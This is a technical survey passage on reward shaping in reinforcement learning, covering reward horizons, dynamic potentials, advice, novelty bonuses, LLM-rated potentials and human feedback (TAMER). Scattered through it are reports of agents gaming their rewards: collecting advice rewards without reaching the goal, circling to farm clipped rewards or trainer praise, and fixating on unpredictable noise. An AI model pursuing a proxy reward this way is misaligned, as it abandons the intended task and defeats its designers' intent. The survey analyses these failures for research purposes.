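Most potentials are rough guesses, so a useful theory has to measure how much a rough guess helps. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by how far ahead a learner must look. A task has a reward horizon of $H$ if two conditions hold at every state that the optimal policy visits. First, the best plan for the next $H$ steps must start with the right action, except for a small chance of failure. Second, the best plan's return must exceed those of other plans by enough, relative to the noise, that a bounded number of trials can identify the best plan. A reward horizon of 1 means that the immediate reward is enough to identify the right action, as it is on average when Φ = $V^*$. If the only reward is a single score at the end of an episode, the horizon can be as long as the episode.

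They then built an algorithm that exploits a short horizon. At each unfamiliar state, it tries every plan of length $H$ often enough to compare their averages, fixes the best first action, and moves on. The number of episodes it needs depends on the number of states that good policies visit, not on the total number of states, which may be much larger. But the number of episodes grows exponentially with $H$. With two actions and no randomness, there are 32,768 plans for a horizon of 15 and 32 for a horizon of 5, so a shaping reward that cuts the horizon from 15 to 5 removes 99.9% of the plans.

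This theorem applies to a purpose-built algorithm that is given the value of $H$. The algorithm would be infeasible for text, where 50,000 possible tokens give 2.5 billion plans of length 2. Laud and DeJong acknowledge that the effect on conventional algorithms is hard to analyse, so they tested it by experiment.

The researchers trained a simulated two-legged walker with ordinary Q-learning, in episodes of about 30 actions. They took the best shaping reward from their earlier work and gave it either after every action or as an average after every 5 or 15 actions. Averaged over ten experiments, the walker first covered 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with immediate shaping, 2,700 with a delay of 5 actions, 4,500 with a delay of 15, and 7,000 with no shaping. The three shaped versions used the same learning algorithm and the same underlying shaping reward, so timing is a plausible cause of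 the differences between them. The fivefold gain over no shaping also reflects the researchers' choice of a shaping reward that had already worked well on this task. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports the same link between a shorter horizon and faster learning in a grid with random transitions.

Neither the definition of the reward horizon nor the algorithm requires the shaping reward to come from a potential. A reward with a short horizon can still give quick, clear feedback that favours the wrong behaviour, as the cyclist's did.

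### Fewer states to search

Nearly two decades later, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, asked how much exploration a rough estimate of $V^*$ can save. Their starting point is UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, so that it explores everything that might still turn out well. They supply it with an estimate $\tilde V$ and assume that for some known factor β,

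$$V^*(s) \le \beta \tilde V(s) \quad \text{in every state } s.$$

The estimate $\tilde V$ can be too low by at most a factor of β. The algorithm scales the exploration bonus with $\tilde V$ and caps its value estimates at $\beta\tilde V$.

The ceiling lets the learner skip whole regions. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 0.8 and the estimate for the state to the left is 0.3. With β = 1.5, the left turn can be worth at most 0.45, so the learner stops taking it after a few tries and never explores the states that can be reached only through it. With β = 3, the ceiling is 0.9, which is above 0.8, so the learner has to explore that region.

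The result is a bound on regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over $T$ episodes. Leaving out logarithms and a second term that grows much more slowly with $T$, it is

$$H\,\beta \tilde V^{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T},$$

where $H$ is now the length of an episode, $\tilde V^{\max}$ the largest estimate, $|A|$ the number of actions and $|S_{\text{remain}}|$ the number of states that the estimate could not rule out. The standard analysis has $H^2$ in place of $H\beta\tilde V^{\max}$ and counts every state. If the estimate rules out three quarters of the states, the square root halves this term. If a task lasts 100 steps but its total reward is at most 1, and $\tilde V$ never exceeds $V^*$, then one factor of 100 becomes at most β.

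In simulated mazes, the gain was large where the learner started in the middle of a double corridor and the estimate ruled out the wrong half. It was much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Factors of 1.2 and 1.5 made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning, especially in the corridors.

These are the clearest theoretical grounds for expecting a rough hint to help, but the algorithm uses the hint to steer exploration and limit optimism, and never adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward. The theorem also assumes a finite table of states, a known reward between 0 and 1 per step, and a ceiling that is valid everywhere. If the ceiling $\beta\tilde V$ were too low along the best route, the learner could prune states it needed. Gupta and colleagues show that a learner can choose $\beta$ from a list of candidates while it trains, though this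 adds a selection problem.

### When a constant shift matters

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state lowers every policy's return by the same amount. This doesn't change which policies are preferred, so in theory it is irrelevant, but it does change the individual rewards. With γ = 0.99, lowering Φ by 100 in these states adds 1 to the shaped reward at every step except the last, where it adds 100 because the potential returns to zero.

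Müller and Kudenko use such shifts to correct a mismatch between rewards and starting values. Starting values are awkward to set in a neural network, but a designer can always shift Φ until good moves exceed the threshold and bad ones do not. Müller and Kudenko tested this on two standard problems, with ten training runs per setting, using DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network.

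In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and every step gives a reward of −1 until it succeeds. With the car's speed as the potential, only the unshifted version and the version that added 1 per step solved the task reliably. The second did best, as predicted, since it cancels the −1. In Cart Pole, the learner receives a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright. Shaping led to faster learning than no shaping when the shift added nothing to each step's reward or subtracted from it, but every shift that added to the reward left performance close to zero. A likely reason is that such a shift lowers the potential far below zero and so makes the final, failing move look very rewarding. Staying upright would bring the same amount of reward over time, but the early estimates don't yet include that future reward.

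The same problem appeared in the table-based version. On a grid with a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.95, the recommended shift put potentials near −20, so any ending, including a time limit, gave a sudden reward of about 20. Some runs converged very quickly, while others got stuck returning to the place where an episode had once timed out.

Discounting also makes smooth potentials give some small steps a reward of the wrong sign, and better tuning cannot fully fix this. At γ = 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 50 to 50.4 is penalised, because it earns 0.99 × 50.4 − 50 ≈ −0.1. Lowering all the potentials below zero removes this penalty but rewards small steps backwards. With γ = 1, as in most language-model training, any increase in potential earns a positive reward, and adding a constant to all the potentials changes only the reward at the last token.

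The potential's scale affects learning speed, as does its offset. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* that finding a good heuristic and a good scale takes trial runs, which also use samples. If a designer needs ten trial runs to find a potential that halves the training time, shaping has so far taken more time than it has saved.

### What policy gradients cancel

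Language models mostly train with policy-gradient methods, and for these the theory is more discouraging. The simplest, REINFORCE, runs a whole episode and then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\; G_t,$$

which raises the probability of each action in proportion to the return-to-go that followed it. Adding up the shaping rewards from step $t$ onward, with Φ set to zero at the end, gives the telescoping sum again:

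$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t).$$

Shaping therefore subtracts from the return-to-go a number that was fixed before the learner chose its action. On average this changes nothing, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\Phi(s) = \Phi(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = \Phi(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves this for potential-based shaping in general. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives the same subtraction for rewards on individual tokens with γ = 1.

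This is a serious problem when rewards are sparse. In the earlier example, a model completes a 100-step calculation correctly in 0.6% of attempts. When a batch contains no correct answer, REINFORCE without shaping makes no update. With shaping, it makes an update for every step, but these updates average to zero over many batches, so they are only noise.

The identity also helps to explain the failures that Gupta and colleagues found. On Cart Pole, the learner scored about 9 out of 500 when they turned advice from a good policy into a potential-style reward, and 499 when they added the same advice directly to the reward. With advice from a bad policy, the scores were 500 and 9. The advice depended on the action as well as the state, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it. Because the shaping terms telescope, the return-to-go falls by the bonus for the action just taken, and the learner receives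 the advice with its sign reversed. One of the two failures on Mountain Car also involved action-dependent advice.

The other used a preference for high speed, which depends only on the state, so the theorem does apply. Potential-based shaping scored 0 there and simple addition 0.63, out of a possible 1 or so. That fits the averaging argument. If the car never reaches the top by chance, correct shaping gives REINFORCE nothing to learn from on average, whereas simple addition changes the goal to driving fast, which sometimes gets the car up the hill. DQN solved a version of the same problem with a similar potential in Müller and Kudenko's experiments, but DQN bootstraps and REINFORCE does not. (The comparison in the 2023 paper is with adding the advice directly, so it does not establish that potential-based shaping was worse than no shaping.)

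Shaping can change the variance of the update even when it leaves the average unchanged. Suppose a policy with one parameter makes a single choice between two equally likely actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. The update is then 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25. A potential of 0.5 makes the update 0.25 in both cases, so a single sample gives the exact average. A potential of 3 makes it −1 or 1.5. The average is still 0.25, but the variance is 25 times as high as without shaping, so the learner needs 25 times as many samples for an equally accurate update. Gupta and colleagues note that overly optimistic potentials cause this, and that even $V^*$ can be too optimistic early in training, when the policy is still far from optimal.

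A potential that reduces variance is doing the job of a baseline, which most algorithms already have. If an algorithm subtracts $b(s)$ from the return-to-go without shaping and $b(s) - \Phi(s)$ with it, then

$$G_t - \Phi(s_t) - \big(b(s_t) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = G_t - b(s_t),$$

and every single update is identical, not just the average. A critic trained on shaped returns learns precisely this shifted baseline. While it is still learning, shaping can raise or lower the variance. Once it has caught up, shaping has no effect on updates that use full returns.

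GRPO removes the shaping without having to learn anything. It compares responses to the same prompt $x$. If each response gets a single score, the sum of its per-token rewards with γ = 1, and the final potential is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(x) from every score. In the earlier example, a potential of 0.4 at the prompt changes the scores from 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The average falls from 1 to 0.6, so the advantages are still 1, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Dividing them by the group's standard deviation doesn't bring the shaping back, and the potentials of intermediate text have no effect either. If the final potential is not zero, shaping does have an effect, but only by changing which response scores best.

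An implementation that keeps a separate return for each token and subtracts only the group's average score would retain the term −Φ($s_t$). This term gives different tokens different advantages and could reduce noise if Φ predicts the final score well. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) notes that variance is highest when there is little discounting, so a better baseline may be useful when γ = 1 (no discounting). But Φ($s_t$) is still just a baseline here, and a designer can subtract it directly without changing the reward.

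The remaining way shaping can affect speed is through bootstrapping. Many methods with a critic estimate the advantage of a step from the reward plus the change in the critic's own estimates, $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, instead of waiting for the full return. If the critic starts at zero and learns one step at a time, its first 300-token response updates only its estimate at the last token, and the score reaches earlier tokens through later updates. Shaping provides a signal at every token from the start. PPO usually blends full returns with bootstrapped ones, so shaping can affect its early training to the extent that PPO relies on the critic.

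The averaging argument does not apply to these early updates, because an untrained critic's estimates do not yet account for the shift. Until the critic learns enough to cancel the potential, a good one can speed up learning and a bad one can push the updates in the wrong direction. Wiewiora's algebra also applies to a critic that learns by these one-step updates. A critic that starts with its estimates at Φ and trains on the base reward produces the same errors as one that starts at zero and trains on the shaped reward.

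## Potentials that change during training

In Wiewiora's equivalence, a potential is a guess that the designer makes once, before training starts. Better guesses often become available during training, as the learner's own value estimates improve, advisers notice new mistakes, and developers retrain the models that rate the learner's progress. The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed Φ, so it doesn't cover these revisions. Laud argued in his 2004 thesis that the potential must converge before the learner can.

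Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it need not. Their rule takes each potential at the moment when the learner occupies the state:

$$F_t = \gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t),$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the version in force when the learner arrives at $s_t$. A potential that the designer or the program revises during training is a dynamic potential.

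### The pairing condition

The proof is the telescoping sum again. The first three discounted terms are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi_1(s_1)-\Phi_0(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi_2(s_2)-\gamma\Phi_1(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi_3(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi_2(s_2)\big).$$

The intermediate potentials still cancel, because the version of Φ added when the learner enters a state is the same one subtracted when it leaves. Devlin and Kudenko sum the shaping rewards over an infinite sequence, which leaves only $-\Phi_0(s_0)$. If episodes end, every version of Φ must be zero wherever an episode ends, as in the static case.

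A program can easily use the wrong potential when the learner leaves a state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a learner can reach a goal in two steps, either through state A for a final reward of 10 or through state B for a final reward of 9. The two routes have returns of 9 and 8.1. The potential is 2 at A and 0 elsewhere, and the designer raises A's potential to 5 while the learner is there. The rule uses the potential A had when the learner arrived, so the learner gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for entering A and loses 2 for leaving, which is also 1.8 after discounting. A program that looks up the current potential on departure subtracts 5 instead, or 4.5 after discounting. The route through A is then worth 9 + 1.8 − 4.5 = 6.3, while the route through B is still worth 8.1, so the learner can be expected to switch to B, the worse route.

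The residue is $\gamma(\Phi_{\text{old}}(A) - \Phi_{\text{new}}(A))$, and it is added only to the return of routes that pass through A. A program can avoid it by storing the potential it computes on arrival and reusing it on departure, or by revising Φ only between episodes. In RLHF, developers could hold Φ fixed while the model writes a batch of responses and update it afterwards. Each batch would then be static shaping, with the same guarantee.

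Devlin and Kudenko tested the rule on a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gave 100. Q-learners in one group drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time they entered a state. Those in a second group drew one between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Averaged over 100 runs, both groups learned the 41-step route but took longer than learners without shaping, which also learned it.

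The test is less severe than it sounds because the potentials kept changing around constant averages, which were 25 everywhere in the first group and half the distance to the goal in the second. The learners therefore faced a fixed potential with noise added, which is easier than a potential that drifts.

In a second test, two agents learned together. They could take a safe reward of 5, or try for 10 and lose 10 if their actions didn't match. Unshaped pairs learned the best joint behaviour less than 10% of the time, and pairs with random potentials learned it more often. With several agents, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents find, and even random potentials did so here by changing how the agents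 explored.

Revising the potential also ends the equivalence between shaping and starting the value table at the potential, because a starting table cannot include later revisions. In the two-state loop, raising Φ($s_1$) from 3 to 5 before the first move gives the shaped learner an error of 4.5 on that move, while a learner whose table started at the old potential still has an error of 2.7.

### What the potential depends on

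The cancellation holds regardless of why the potential changed, so even a learner that can raise its own potential gains nothing by doing so within an episode. If its arrival at a state raises Φ there from 3 to 30, it receives an extra 27γ on arrival and loses 27 one step later, which discounting reduces to 27γ.

What the theorem guarantees depends on why the potential changes. Bahrpeyma distinguishes potentials that follow a fixed schedule from those that depend on the learner's value estimates, policy or stored data. If the potential follows a schedule, adding the time to the state makes the shaped task an ordinary Markov decision process again, and the guarantee carries over to the original task. If the potential depends on the learner, the state would also have to include the learner's parameters. Bahrpeyma argues that a guarantee for this much larger process does not establish invariance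 in the original one.

This caution looks too strong for a single episode, since $\Phi_0(s_0)$ is fixed when the episode begins and shifts every possible outcome equally. It matters more for a learner that pools experience from many episodes, because the shift differs between them. It also matters for monitoring progress, since a rise in shaped return from 5 to 7 could mean that behaviour improved by 2 or that the potential of the starting state fell by 2.

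Bahrpeyma describes a weaker theorem, published by Lidayan and colleagues in 2025, for learner-dependent signals whose potentials are defined on the learner's whole history. If such a potential is bounded and only increases during training, then for any chosen margin, the learner's policy eventually stays within that margin of the best return.

The most obvious learner-dependent potential is the learner's own value estimate, since the ideal static potential is $V^*$. It spares the designer the work of inventing Φ, but it makes the estimate depend on itself. Suppose a critic $V$ trains on the shaped reward and the designer sets Φ = η$V$ for some scale η. Hold the policy fixed and let the critic learn fully between revisions. Shaping subtracts the potential from the value, so

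$$V_{k+1} = V^\pi - \eta V_k.$$

If a state has a true value of 10 and the critic starts at 0, then with η = 1 the critic alternates between 10 and 0 forever. With η = 0.5, it moves to 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, and eventually converges to 6.67. The differences between actions in a state are still correct once the critic has caught up with its target, but the critic has to keep relearning that target because it changes as the critic learns.

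Training a separate estimate on the base reward avoids the loop, but the estimate then gives the learner little information that an ordinary critic would not, unless it learns faster than the critic, for instance by using a coarser description of the states. Bahrpeyma cites convergence analyses of adaptive methods by Marom and Rosman in 2018 and by Adamczyk and colleagues in 2025, but both apply to values stored in tables, whereas language models use neural networks.

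### Stored data, value estimates and normalised rewards

Algorithms such as DQN keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them many times. The potential may have changed by the time a transition is reused. In the earlier example, suppose the buffer contains the two moves through A, stored when Φ(A) was 2, and Φ(A) is now 5.

| Shaping rewards used in replay | Start → A | A → goal | Discounted sum |
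|---|---|---|---|
| Both as recorded | 1.8 | −2 | 0 |
| Arrival term refreshed, departure term as recorded | 4.5 | −2 | 2.7 |
| Departure term refreshed, arrival term as recorded | 1.8 | −5 | −2.7 |
| Both refreshed | 4.5 | −5 | 0 |

According to Bahrpeyma, updating only one of the two potential terms violates the theorem's condition. Updating both is sound, but it is static shaping under the current potential Φ, so the learner solves a sequence of static problems as Φ changes.

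Keeping the rewards as recorded is not as safe as the table suggests, because a bootstrapping learner combines moves from different episodes. It might learn the value of leaving A from a recent episode, in which leaving subtracted 5 from the reward, and the value of entering A from an old one, in which entering added 1.8. The residue of −2.7 then returns, even though every episode in the buffer is correctly paired. Refreshing both terms removes the residue from the rewards.

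The learner's existing estimates can still be out of date. Suppose two actions in a state are truly worth 10 and 9, and the state's potential falls from 5 to 2. If the learner has recently updated only the worse action, its estimate is 9 − 2 = 7, while the better action's estimate is still 10 − 5 = 5. A learner that mostly picks the action with the highest estimate will keep choosing the worse one until random exploration corrects the other estimate. When a potential rises, the neglected action looks too good, so the learner soon tries it and corrects the estimate. With enough exploration and a potential that settles, these errors fade. The theorem compares only finished policies, so it doesn't guarantee how long that takes or cover what happens in a neural network.

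Reward normalisation can stop shaping rewards from cancelling even when Φ never changes. Many implementations divide each reward by a running estimate of the rewards' spread. If that estimate doubles from 1 to 2 while the learner is at A, the learner gains 1.8 on arrival and loses only 1 on departure, for a net gain of 0.9 after discounting. Clipping rewards to a range can do more damage. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1 and there is no discounting, a learner can gain 2.4 by climbing three steps that each raise the potential by 0.8. When it drops back in a single move, it loses 1 instead of 2.4, so it gains 1.4 per lap and is rewarded for circling, as the cyclist was. Normalising or clipping only the base reward, then adding the shaping reward unchanged, preserves the cancellation.

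### Advice translated into potentials

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to assign numbers to states. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to turn any advice reward $R^\dagger$ into a dynamic potential. While the learner trains, a second value function Φ(s, a) learns to predict the return from $-R^\dagger$, and the shaping reward is

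$$F_t = \gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t,a_t).$$

The minus sign makes $F$ equal the advice $R^\dagger$ on average once Φ has settled, because $\Phi(s,a)$ then equals $-R^\dagger(s,a)$ plus the discounted average of the next potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that shaping subtracts only the initial potential $\Phi_0(s,a)$ from each action's value. If so, starting Φ at zero would leave the best policy unchanged.

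These two results conflict. A learner that receives the base reward $R$ plus an extra reward that averages $R^\dagger$ is maximising $R + R^\dagger$, and the 1999 theorem shows that adding an unrestricted reward like this can change the optimal policy.

The experiments did not expose the problem because the advice in both was helpful, and following it too closely would not have looked like a failure. In the first, a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the advice was a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Learners that received this reward directly got worse over time because they found a way to collect it without reaching the goal, while learners that used the translated version improved much faster than unshaped ones. The method also performed best in the second, a cart-pole task.

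Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake, which is that subtracting $\Phi_0$ is correct only for the first action the learner ever takes. From time $t$ onward, the telescoping sum leaves $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, which depends on the action and so can change how the actions rank. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8 under the base reward, and advice in favour of the second has lowered its potential to −3 while the first action's potential stays at 0. The shaped values are then 10 and 11, so the worse action ranks first. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem is unaffected because their potentials depend only on the state.

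To confirm this, Behboudian and colleagues used a 2-by-2 grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, learners using the 2015 method did not converge to the best route, and more initial exploration did not help. Adding $\Phi_t$ back when choosing actions repaired the policy. But with an adviser who rewarded moves towards the goal, the repaired method learned more slowly than no advice at all. In their account, good advice makes Φ steadily more negative, so the amount added back outweighs the earlier potentials that went into the shaping reward, and the learner avoids the recommended actions.

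Their replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The learner keeps one table $Q$ for the base reward and one table Φ for the negated advice, and when it acts greedily it chooses the action with the highest

$$Q_t(s,a) - \xi_t\Phi_t(s,a).$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, advice has no influence, and the learner can converge as an unadvised one would if it still has enough time and exploration left. The invariance comes from removing the advice, so any bonus would have the same guarantee if the designer removed it early enough.

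PIES found the best route on the small grid under both advisers. It also learned faster than an unadvised learner on the 20-by-20 grid (50 runs) and on cart-pole (30 runs), but the authors tested those larger tasks only with good advice. They chose C separately in each case. On the small grid they set it to 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one, so the bad advice disappeared ten times as quickly. A designer who already knew which advice was bad enough to need the lower setting could ignore that advice instead. The reported speed-ups also don't count the trial runs used to choose C and the learning rates.

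### Corrections for novelty bonuses

Another common addition is a bonus for novelty, which keeps a learner exploring when the base reward is rare. Random network distillation (RND), for example, gives a bonus for observations that a second network predicts badly, usually because the learner has seldom seen them. The bonus depends on the whole training history and shrinks as observations become familiar, so it isn't designed as a potential. It can also mislead the learner, which may keep watching a screen of random noise because the noise never becomes predictable.

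Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, compare several ways of making such bonuses safe. Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) pays the bonus as usual and reclaims the accumulated amount on the last step. Generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when to reclaim each bonus, for instance after a fixed delay. Take a four-step episode with γ = 1:

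| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty bonus | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| After PBIM | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| After GRM with a delay of one step | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods require episodes that end and a bonus that does not depend on actions the learner takes after receiving it. GRM also requires the program to take back every bonus exactly once. A normalised variant of PBIM first subtracts an average bonus from each earlier step, which reduces the incentive to prolong an episode.

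Discounting makes the penalty needed to cancel an early bonus grow with the length of the episode. To cancel a bonus of 1 from the first step, the last step of an $N$-step episode must carry a penalty of $1/\gamma^{N-1}$. With γ = 0.99, that is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. At γ = 1 the penalty stays at 1, but the bonus would then have no effect in the usual form of GRPO.

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change whether an action is worse than the policy's average. It keeps separate value estimates for the base reward and the bonus. If an action is worse than average under the base reward, ADOPS lowers the bonus where necessary, by just enough to keep the action worse overall. If the action is at least as good as average, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good. Suppose an action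 has a base advantage of −1 and the bonus gives it an advantage of 3. The combined advantage is 2, so ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 2 from the bonus. If the bonus gave it only 0.5, the combined advantage would still be negative, and ADOPS would not change the bonus.

The method does not require episodes to end or later actions to be restricted, and it can leave a lasting difference in total bonus between actions. But Forbes and colleagues assume accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that never settles on a policy if changing one action would clearly improve it. The proof covers only the set of optimal policies, so the guarantee would not apply to RLHF with a KL penalty.

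PBIM and GRM both sped up training in earlier tests on grids and a cliff-walking task. Forbes and colleagues then tested them on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a learner rarely scores at all without a novelty bonus. They ran each PBIM variant once, and none scored. GRM did best with a delay of one step, but it still finished below plain RND over ten runs per variant (p = 0.009 with normalisation and 0.031 without). Forbes and colleagues attribute the poor results to the deductions that cancel earlier bonuses, which can grow extremely large. The averaging argument for policy gradients suggests a further reason. If these deductions always cancel a bonus within the episode, the learner's full return contains no lasting incentive to explore, which the bonus was meant to provide in this game.

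They also tested an adapted PIES, which reduced the novelty bonus to zero by the middle of training. It did well at first, but its performance fell as the bonus vanished, and it never recovered. ADOPS and two variants clearly beat it over 20 runs each. Only one variant also beat plain RND by a statistically significant margin, and its p-value of 0.038 is modest evidence in a paper with at least eight such comparisons. That variant phased the correction in gradually because early value estimates are poor.

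These tests compared the scores learners reached in a fixed amount of training rather than the steps they needed to reach a given score. The variant that learned fastest also started with a novelty bonus half the usual size. Forbes and colleagues suspect that the usual bonus is too large, which would also explain the early success of PIES. Comparing this variant with plain RND at half strength would separate the effect of the correction from the effect of the smaller bonus.

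### Potentials from language and vision models

Language models can rate how close a situation is to a goal without task-specific training. Some systems, such as Eureka and Text2Reward, have a language model write the whole reward function, with no guarantee that it preserves the best policy. Using the model's rating as the potential Φ should be safer, because Φ can be badly wrong without changing which policy is best. Two recent designs rely on this argument, and implementation details matter in both.

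Bahrpeyma describes a 2026 preprint in which Müller and Kudenko train a potential on a vision-language model's preferences. They retrain it periodically, recompute the shaping rewards in the replay buffer, and cite the 2012 theorem for invariance. Bahrpeyma could not confirm the invariance claim because the description leaves unclear whether the program refreshes both terms of each stored transition. Refreshing both would make the rewards sound as static shaping at each moment, but refreshing only one would leave residues like those in the replay table. A learned potential will not be zero at the end of an episode unless the designer forces it to be, so its value there needs checking too.

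In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and rate progress towards the current one between 0 and 1. The potential $\Phi(s, g)$ is a multiple of the rating for state $s$ and subgoal $g$. They state that shaping with any bounded potential leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however wrong the ratings are.

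Their algorithm does not meet the pairing condition when the subgoal changes. It computes both terms with the old subgoal, $\gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g)$, and on the next step subtracts the potential of $s'$ under the new one. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the learner has just picked up a key. The new state is rated 1 for "pick up the key" and 0.2 for the next subgoal, "open the door". The first term adds 0.9, and the next step subtracts 0.2, or 0.18 after discounting, which leaves a net gain of 0.72. The shaping therefore rewards the learner for completing subgoals. Computing the first term with the new subgoal, $\gamma\Phi(s',g') - \Phi(s,g)$, would restore the cancellation. The program would also need to store each rating, since a language model may rate the same state differently when asked twice.

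Such payments would matter because many of the subgoals are unnecessary. Hounwanou and colleagues had the language model Qwen-2.5 (14 billion parameters) plan 20 small grid tasks and compared its plans with handwritten ones. Its plans averaged eight subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the handwritten plan. (The comparison relied on shared words, so it may have missed some paraphrases.)

The terminal condition, that the potential be zero at the end, also fails. Their numerical check uses three states in a row with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Moving forward twice earns a final reward of 1, while the alternative action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the learner to the start. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report that the best shaped value falls from 0.9 to 0.71. If the potential were zero at the end, it would fall to −0.1. The difference of 0.81 is the final potential of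 1, discounted over two steps.

The best policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, but some bounded potentials would change it. If the potential is −2 at the final state and 0 elsewhere, finishing is worth 0.9 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.72. Moving forward once, returning to the start and repeating this forever is worth about −0.47, so a learner would do better never to finish. Ratings between 0 and 1 cannot produce this potential, but they can still make the wrong ending worth more than the right one in a task with several endings.

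Hounwanou and colleagues ran a small trial to check that the components worked together. It exposed a mismatch between the wording of the subgoals and the test for completing them. They did not measure a speed-up, and they left the comparison with other methods to later work. The median plan took about 58 seconds to generate on their hardware, so a comparison that counted only training steps would leave out a substantial amount of time.

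## Feedback given by people while the learner acts

A person can give a learner frequent feedback without writing any code by praising or criticising its moves as it acts. Unlike a fixed reward, this feedback can differ for the same action depending on how the learner behaved before. A trainer may praise a dog for walking around a flowerbed if it used to trample the flowers, but scold it for the same detour if it already knew a shorter way. How much the feedback helps depends on how the learner interprets it.

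### Predicting the trainer

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) does without a base reward. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that a trainer's feedback follows some function $H(s,a)$ and fit a model $\hat H$ to it by supervised learning. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat H(s,a').$$

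The agent doesn't add up the feedback it expects in later steps, because an attentive trainer has already considered a move's long-term effects. It therefore uses $H$ as an action value, with a discount factor that is effectively 0. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes this as reward shaping for a learner that looks only one step ahead, but strictly speaking, TAMER replaces the reward.

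People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so in a fast task the learner may take several actions before the feedback arrives. TAMER spreads each signal over recent actions according to the probability that the trainer meant each action. It does not update its model when the trainer gives no feedback, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Knox and Stone report that nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared 66 lines on average. The best comparable method that updated after every move had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Methods that searched over whole policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 100 games or more. In Mountain Car, agents with human trainers did better than a well-tuned conventional learner for five episodes, and then the two were about equal. Human training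 therefore sped up learning only early on. These comparisons also leave out the practice each trainer had with earlier agents before the reported runs.

### Loops made of praise

A designer might instead treat $\hat H$ as a reward and have the agent maximise its long-run sum. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that this can go wrong because people tend to give more praise than criticism. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more praise in total, and the other had given equal amounts. This was true even of trainers whose Tetris agents could hardly clear a line. Because reaching the goal ends the praise, an agent that looks far ahead can do better by circling, as the simulated cyclist did, a problem Knox and Stone call positive circuits.

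To test this, they first took reward models from 19 Mountain Car trainers and had agents maximise them with different discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. But the trainers had been teaching agents with γ = 0, and might have given different feedback to an agent that looked further ahead.

A second experiment dealt with this by fixing γ before training began. The task was a 30-state grid whose shortest route took 19 steps, and 42 trainers provided usable data. Agents with γ = 0 reached the goal five times more often than agents with γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) or γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). At γ = 0.99 and above, most trainers adapted by giving more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the γ = 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key worked. But 35 of the 42 trainers still created at least one circuit with a positive total reward,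 which an agent maximising undiscounted reward would repeat forever.

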